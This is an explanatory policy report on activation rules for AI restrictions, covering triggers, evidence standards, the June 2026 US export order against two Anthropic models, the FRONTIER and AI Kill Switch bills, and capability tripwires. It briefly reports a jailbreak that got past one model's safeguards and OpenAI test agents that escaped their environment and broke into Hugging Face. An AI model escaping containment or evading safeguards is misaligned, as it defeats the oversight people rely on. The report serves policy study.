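# Activation rules for stricter AI restrictions: triggers, evidence, decision-makers and checks

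## The parts of an activation rule

An activation rule sets out in advance when a stricter restriction on artificial intelligence takes effect, who may bring it into force, what evidence they need, and how the restriction ends. The restriction might be a pause in the sale of one AI system, or a halt to the training of every system above a certain size. It has no effect until the rule's condition is met, whereas an outright ban applies from its first day. Governments already use both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most of the jurisdictions it surveyed rely mainly on either absolute or conditional bans and seldom mix the two. In the European Union, 90 percent of the prohibitions are conditional. It found no threshold or trigger shared across the jurisdictions.

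Most such rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually define these models by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would instead cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market rates. A computing threshold determines which models a rule covers, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. To judge that, regulators and companies use capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

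Computing thresholds also become outdated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. On those figures, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched a year from now by one that takes between about 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵, which would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition. Barnett proposes lowering the threshold as methods improve, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions only a power to raise it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives another reason to doubt these thresholds, because the large initial training run, which they measure best, is becoming less central to AI development.

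### Six choices

Suppose a country adopts this invented rule:

> If two separate test teams find that a model can coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the director of the national AI agency may suspend the model's release, giving written reasons. The developer may appeal to a court while the suspension stands. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the director makes a new finding, or sooner if the developer proves that its safeguards work.

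The trigger is the model's ability to coach a novice. The drafter could instead have picked a forecast of serious harm or an incident such as a death or a break-in. Unlike an incident trigger, a capability trigger can operate before anything has gone wrong, but it depends on the quality of the tests.

The rule specifies how sure the director must be. Two teams have to reach the same result, and the director has to put the finding in writing, with reasons. A looser rule would accept one team's suspicion, while a stricter one would require a laboratory trial with real novices and harmless stand-in materials, which could take months while the model stays on the market.

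The director is the invoker, the person with authority to activate the restriction. A single official can act within an afternoon, but can also act on a private error or a grudge. A five-member commission that needs three votes is harder to rush into a decision but slower to convene. Either kind of invoker needs the power to enforce its decision, which many existing bodies lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classes nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, and five of them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers.

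A restriction that suspends release stops the public from using the model, but the developer may still keep it, run it inside the company and use it to help train a successor. Suspending release therefore doesn't address theft of the model or what the model might do on the developer's own computers.

In the example, a court reviews the suspension, which stays in force during the appeal. That detail matters most in practice, because otherwise a developer with good lawyers could keep the model on sale until the case closes. The last choice is how the suspension ends. The 90-day limit is a sunset clause, so the director must find fresh grounds to continue the suspension or let it expire. The early exit gives the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly.

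The two House bills of July 2026 fill in the same six parts quite differently. Neither is law, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking hers by December. The table gives the July versions.

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | An incident that has already occurred, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people |
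| Evidence | A preliminary determination for a provisional order, a written finding for a final one | A determination that the incident occurred, with no further standard |
| Invoker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Restriction | Suspension or limits on development, deployment or internal use | Action proportionate to the incident, up to full shutdown |
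| Review | Expedited hearing with the burden on the Secretary; federal courts in Washington | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with the order still in force; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Ending | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final); renewal of a final order only on a fresh finding | None stated |

The gap in the last row is in Lieu's bill. Under the bill's wording, an order would run until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside.

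### Automatic rules, discretionary rules and promises

The invented rule is discretionary because the director "may" suspend the release. The finding permits the restriction, and the director then decides whether to impose it. With "must" instead of "may", the rule would be close to automatic, because the finding would bring the restriction into force and the director would only sign the paper.

Both House bills make activation discretionary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act on the referral. If the Secretary does issue an order, the Secretary must lift it once its conditions are met or the risk has passed.

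Nobody can lobby to stop an automatic rule from taking effect, and developers know beforehand which restrictions a given test result will bring, but they can also plan around the rule. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares this with banking, where fixed thresholds led firms to behave strategically near them. It warns that AI companies may race to cross a milestone before stricter controls arrive, or conceal that they have crossed it. Mehta's alternative also comes from banking, where supervisors watch a public indicator, the gap between credit and national income, and must respond to it openly but keep the final decision. Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI, called "guided discretion", using an index of how fast the leading companies' systems are advancing. The proposal also includes a hybrid element, in which measures averaged over a recent window, from weeks to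 a few quarters long, set the ordinary level of control, and a dangerous result on an evaluation named in advance tightens the controls at once.

Nobody has yet run the index on real companies, and Mehta concedes that it could not distinguish genuine acceleration from competitive racing. The hybrid is still useful because a drafter can make the first, mild step automatic and leave the severe one to judgment.

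It also matters who enforces the rule. Several AI companies have published if-then commitments, promises that a model with a stated capability will have stated safeguards. Such a promise can contain all six parts, but the company invokes it, judges its own case and can rewrite the text. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite replaced its earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. By contrast, a developer that defied an order under the FRONTIER Act would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability if the violation was willful. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, regarded company promises as prototypes for regulation and did not expect them alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. This concession is more telling because Karnofsky helped to develop the idea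 and is married to Anthropic's president.

### False and missed activation

An invoker can make two kinds of error. One is a false activation, where the director suspends a harmless model. The developer then loses income, and customers lose a tool they may have built a business or a hospital service around. The other is a missed activation, where the director leaves a dangerous model on sale.

Capability evaluations can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model that looks incapable may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, and one that looks capable may have memorized similar problems, as Karnofsky points out. Most current evaluations also use tasks that are easier than the feared act. A poor score on a biology quiz is therefore decent evidence that a model could not guide someone making a biological weapon, but a good score does not show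 that it could.

Adding a check usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an invented example, each of the two test teams catches 80 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both teams must agree, the rule catches only 64 of the dangerous models and flags one harmless one. If either team's finding is enough, it catches 96 dangerous models and flags 19 harmless ones. The tests are equally accurate in both cases. Requiring a second signature, a longer notice period or greater expected damage involves a similar trade-off.

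*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for requiring developers to report a loss of control over a model even if it harmed nobody, while letting the government act only on large events. This is slightly overstated, because an impending catastrophe is enough for an emergency order, even if nobody has died. But officials would still learn of some events that they could not act on. This choice favours fewer false activations.

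A better test reduces both mistaken and missed activations, so reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. Appeals and expiry dates apply after activation, so they can shorten a mistaken suspension without making the first order harder to issue. But an expiry date can also cause a missed activation later, for example if a suspension lapses on day 90 because the new tests are late.

The threshold for activation should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is present, *F* the harm from a false activation and *M* the harm from a missed one, and assume that the restriction works. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from activating and *pM* from holding back, so activating is better once *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed activation is nine times as harmful, it falls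 to 10 percent. Karnofsky describes a practical version of a low threshold, a "buffer" that brings in the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Disagreements about activation rules are often about *F* and *M* rather than the tests.

### In reserve, now, or not at all

Holding restrictions in reserve spares models that lack the dangerous capability. It also lets people who expect the danger within a year accept the same rule as people who expect it never to arrive, since the second group foresees little expense beyond the testing. Karnofsky counts this compromise among the benefits of the approach. Some business leaders also support reserve powers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called in November 2026 for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Support is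 uneven, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that shutdown duties, among the most disputed parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, disappeared from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

Those who want action now doubt that the trigger will operate in time. Barnett argues that there are no clear "points of no return", and that governments may recognize one only after passing it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, and no known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A rule that waits for a finding about a finished model may therefore take effect after restriction has become harder. To keep a later halt possible without asking for one now, Barnett proposes tracking chips, developing ways to monitor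 them and making companies report capabilities.

Other proposals reverse the activation rule by restricting AI first and lifting the restriction when a condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Approval regulation, which governs aircraft and medicines, works the same way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a developer would have to make a safety case for a model's release before starting development. A single statute can also use both approaches. *Taking control* (2023) paired an emergency shutdown power with a cap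 on computing that would apply immediately.

A third group distrusts the reserve power itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed the abuse of government powers among the dangers of regulating these models, along with the risk that industry would shape the rules in its own favour. Mehta warns that an official with this much power could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors, or punish a company that has fallen out of political favour. A harsher government could also inherit powers that a milder one created. Mehta recommends court review, limits on the use of reported data and sunset clauses, but accepts that these only reduce the risk.

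Officials may try to restrict AI models whether or not Congress has written a rule for doing so. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that month, and lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal actors to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under its emergency section. For someone who fears this power, that limit may be the best argument for a written rule, though an official could still claim that it doesn't cover restrictions imposed on other grounds, such as export control.

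## What happened when the United States restricted two models without an activation rule

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Congress had never written a rule for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so the department turned to export-control law, which mostly governs goods and technical information that leave the country. In the 18 days before the department withdrew the order, officials and the company worked out under pressure most of what an activation rule would have settled in advance.

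### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that seem to ask for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

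Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The government learned of it, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model or letting a "foreign person" use it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

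The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It shut both models off for everyone within hours.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June and continued talks daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having decided that the safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, though only to vetted users. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had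 lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) later described the reversal as partial, but Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) also records the order as revoked on 30 June.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period of an ordinary regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. Those letters concerned specific trading partners, whereas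 the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first an odd basis for an order against all foreign nationals. The licence requirement covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence use he feared.

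The larger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends a question and gets an answer. The model's weights, the numbers that would let another person run a copy, stay on the company's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website.

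In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) both take the bill as a sign that Commerce does not yet have this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

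Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so access can leak some of what makes a model valuable. But the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't do so for access to a model.

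Rozenshtein raises another theory, under which a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory could support limiting those answers, but it could support banning all foreign use only if the filters meant to catch them were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had access to the letter, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government's case is strongest for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for restricting ordinary customers, far more of whom lost access.

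Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which restored the company's access but did not settle whether the order had been lawful.

### The order against the six parts

Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his letter, so information about the trigger comes from later statements and press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a House hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this. According to S&P Global, he said the restriction "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Anthropic confirmed that the order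 followed the Amazon report.

By that account, a safeguard failure triggered the order, but developers could not tell from the order how serious a failure had to be to trigger a restriction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

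The two sides also disagree about the evidence. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, mentions previously unknown vulnerabilities and working attack code. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of one narrow technique. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, and all eight reproduced that demonstration.

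If that result holds, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and the order was a false activation. But Anthropic ran the test, and it had the most to lose. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This would count heavily against the order if the center confirmed it. Kessler told the hearing that risk assessment was the center's job, not his bureau's. An independent team could settle much of the dispute by running Amazon's prompts on the same set of models and publishing the results.

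The lack of an agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity was part of the problem. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique.

Lutnick signed the order, and Kessler testified that it went through no interagency review because "is informed" letters don't require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve this letter. Kessler may be right about such letters in general. But in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four House members pointed out that the second provision Lutnick had cited has its own interagency and public-notice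 process, in 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(2)(B). Kessler did not address that process in his answer, as S&P Global reported it.

Leaving the decision to one political appointee also made it hard to dispel suspicions that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sign-off by his department would therefore have done little to reduce those suspicions. None of this proves a political motive. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its own new model only to a small group of partners, so officials' worries weren't confined to one company.

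The arrangement was fast. Both models were off within hours of the letter, three days after their release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, holding a hearing first would have given attackers time to use it.

The evidence that officials tried anything milder first comes only from reports. Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report of similar requests. Anthropic did not address the claim in either of its statements.

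Milder measures were possible. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often, and Commerce readmitted selected users by listing them in an annex to its second letter. The annex fell between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, although Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that the government had no such option. It came only after two weeks, during which allied countries went without a tool for their cyber defences.

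Lutnick's first letter set out how to apply for a licence, but applicants cannot use that process to contest the reasons for the restriction. Anthropic complied and negotiated. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), unnamed people familiar with the talks said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic met the government's security concerns.

No public document described what meeting them would involve, and the order had no expiry date. In the letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to its most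 advanced models, lend staff to government testers and set aside computing power for government research. No published document makes these promises a condition of lifting the order. But without a written condition, Anthropic could not insist on release on the grounds that the flaw had been repaired, and officials were free to ask for more.

The order may also influence companies that never receive one. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not join the scheme.

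### The two bills of July

Two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives five weeks later, on 23 July 2026. By then lawmakers had a second incident to consider, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

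The bill reaches fewer companies than its $100 million computing threshold suggests. It covers a company only if it also offers the system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore miss a developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use. This gap matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could close the gap in the first update.

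Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four co-sponsors, two from each party. The bill turns one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair had released earlier, into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office.

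| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with Commerce |
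| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed outside body to assess its risk controls continuously |

The emergency power would apply to all three tiers, but only the very large developers would have to retain the licensed body that refers imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce. For smaller developers, the Secretary would rely mainly on the companies' own incident reports. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting.

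Neither bill would clearly have authorized the June order. Lieu's bill requires a past incident, and a jailbreak that had harmed nobody does not seem to qualify. The jailbreak would count as an imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act only if Sacks was right about how serious it was. Lieu's bill also does not change export-control law, so Commerce could send another such letter.

Lieu said in August that he wanted his bill passed this year (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), but it has not become law. The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and had taken no further action by 9 September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Any bill that Congress has not passed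 by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

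## Tying a restriction to a capability finding

The order of June 2026 followed the failure of a safeguard, but nobody had settled beforehand which abilities made that safeguard necessary or how strong it had to be. An if-then commitment settles both before the model exists by tying stated safeguards to a stated capability. In Karnofsky's version, the developer must also delay release or further development until the safeguards are in place.

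### From a threat to a rule

The drafter starts by identifying a threat. Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons, which few people know how to make. An expert who coached a novice closely, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work, might supply much of the missing knowledge. If a model could coach as well as the expert, everyone with access to it would in effect have such an adviser. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis. Experts disagree about how easily an individual could make a biological weapon, and controls on key materials might stop even someone with good advice.

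The next step is to define the tripwire capability, the ability that would make the threat serious. "Knows a lot of biology" is too broad, since it also describes a textbook. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. His footnotes roughly define this person as someone with a college education but no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. If the drafter raised that threshold to 50 percent, the rule would not apply to a model that let two in five such attempts succeed.

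The drafter then needs evaluations that would reveal the capability. Ideally, researchers would ask capable novices to make the weapon, give the model to only some of them, and count the successes in each group. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in. Researchers can also let novices message a human expert, record where the advice helps, and then put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with the expert's. Written questions about chemistry and biology are the cheapest substitute and the least like the real task.

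*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, as a check on quicker tests. For a tripwire about helping people make a weapon, the limit eval could test whether the model can coach an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passes might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test would remain to show this, so the developer should arguably act as if the model had the capability. The limit eval also helps designers choose what the quicker tests should measure. If a model must be able to do a certain task before it can pass the limit eval, failing that task is evidence that the model is still some way from the tripwire.

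The last step is to specify the measures, of which the weapons example has two. The developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. The second measure is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

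Both measures specify a result but not a method, so someone has to judge whether the developer has achieved that result. For release, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group of testers who try to extract the dangerous advice and approve the safeguards only if their attempts fail. For storage, the research organization RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of thief.

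### Six candidate tripwires

The same method can produce tripwires for other threats. Karnofsky's second paper proposes six, after conversations with company teams, government AI institutes and subject experts.

| Tripwire capability | Damage Karnofsky considers plausible | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Novices attempt equally hard but harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help |
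| Raising several moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly well above that of a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a moderately funded state's remote hacking to the level of the leading intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Cyber specialists attempt difficult attacks on organizations that have agreed to take part |
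| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Security researchers use the model, and testers measure whether they find and exploit flaws faster |
| Greatly increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent | Hard to quantify, but includes manipulated elections | Experts design an AI campaign and compare its cost per changed vote with that of ordinary methods |
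| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerating AI progress | Speculative, with some people invoking extinction | The model attempts tasks from real AI research jobs, and developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky wants a tripwire to meet five conditions. A model with the capability must plausibly add to the risks society already faces. Reducing the risk must be difficult, because developers can apply an easy fix immediately, without a conditional rule. The risk must include a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The capability's description must be precise enough for someone to design a limit eval from it. Finally, the capability must be one that might emerge fairly soon.

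These conditions exclude some real harms. A model might be very good at fraud, but after the first incidents banks would probably improve their defences, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses became overwhelming. If-then commitments are also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because they are designed to prevent a few large events and are less useful for noticing and correcting a gradual trend.

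Some of the six candidate tripwires meet the damage condition better than others. Karnofsky concedes that the two cyber tripwires are probably weaker than some of the others. The 2017 NotPetya attack, one of the most expensive on record, cost an estimated $10 billion, so the case for the software-flaw tripwire depends on such attacks becoming much more common. The persuasion tripwire has no damage figure. When Karnofsky wrote, there was no in-depth public study of the threat behind any of the six. A legislator could reasonably adopt the weapons tripwires first and ask for more evidence on the rest.

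Automated AI research is on the list because it could speed up the arrival of every other capability, although it would do no direct damage. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, explains that once AI systems can improve themselves, developers struggle to put a limit on what those systems will be able to do next. This tripwire therefore works as an early warning for the other five.

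### Where the design came from

Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR developed the approach with outside advisers in early 2023. Anthropic published the first company version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable unless they reduced it. Karnofsky credits the name "if-then commitments" to another paper. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors also discussed the idea in a 2024 article in *Science*.

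The early company policies differed in what they required once a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards and promised to pause if it could not provide them. OpenAI rated models from low to critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind named its critical capabilities but would choose safeguards case by case.

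The "if" part was often vague too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written when these policies were less than a year old, criticized phrases such as a "substantial increase" in the risk of misuse. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model met that description, and a company facing expensive safeguards had a reason to decide that it didn't. The federation still thought the policies were worth encouraging, but it wanted numerical triggers wherever the science allowed them.

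### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how likely a given harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a risk threshold under which a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

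Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. These use capability as a proxy for risk, but it can be a poor one because risk also depends on a model's safeguards and on conditions outside the model. A test of raw ability would have given the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their different safeguards exposed the public to different dangers. If suppliers screened every order for dangerous biological material,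 a model's advice might no longer be enough to produce a weapon, and a restriction based on capability alone would become a false activation.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is the better measure in principle, but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to rely on for decisions. They recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

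In an invented example, a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a catastrophic attack. It estimates that 20 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, that 1 in 100 of them would get past the safeguards, and that none could succeed without the model's help. An average of 0.2 people a year would then get that help. To keep the yearly risk within the limit, each of them could have at most a 0.5 percent chance of success (0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001), which is therefore the capability threshold for those safeguards. If the model instead gave each of them a 10 percent chance, Karnofsky's illustrative figure, the safeguards could let through no more than 1 in 2,000 would-be attackers.

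The arithmetic ties safeguards to capability, because a more capable model needs proportionately stronger ones. But it also relies on guesses, since nobody knows whether 2, 20 or 200 people would try, and the threshold changes in proportion to that number. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

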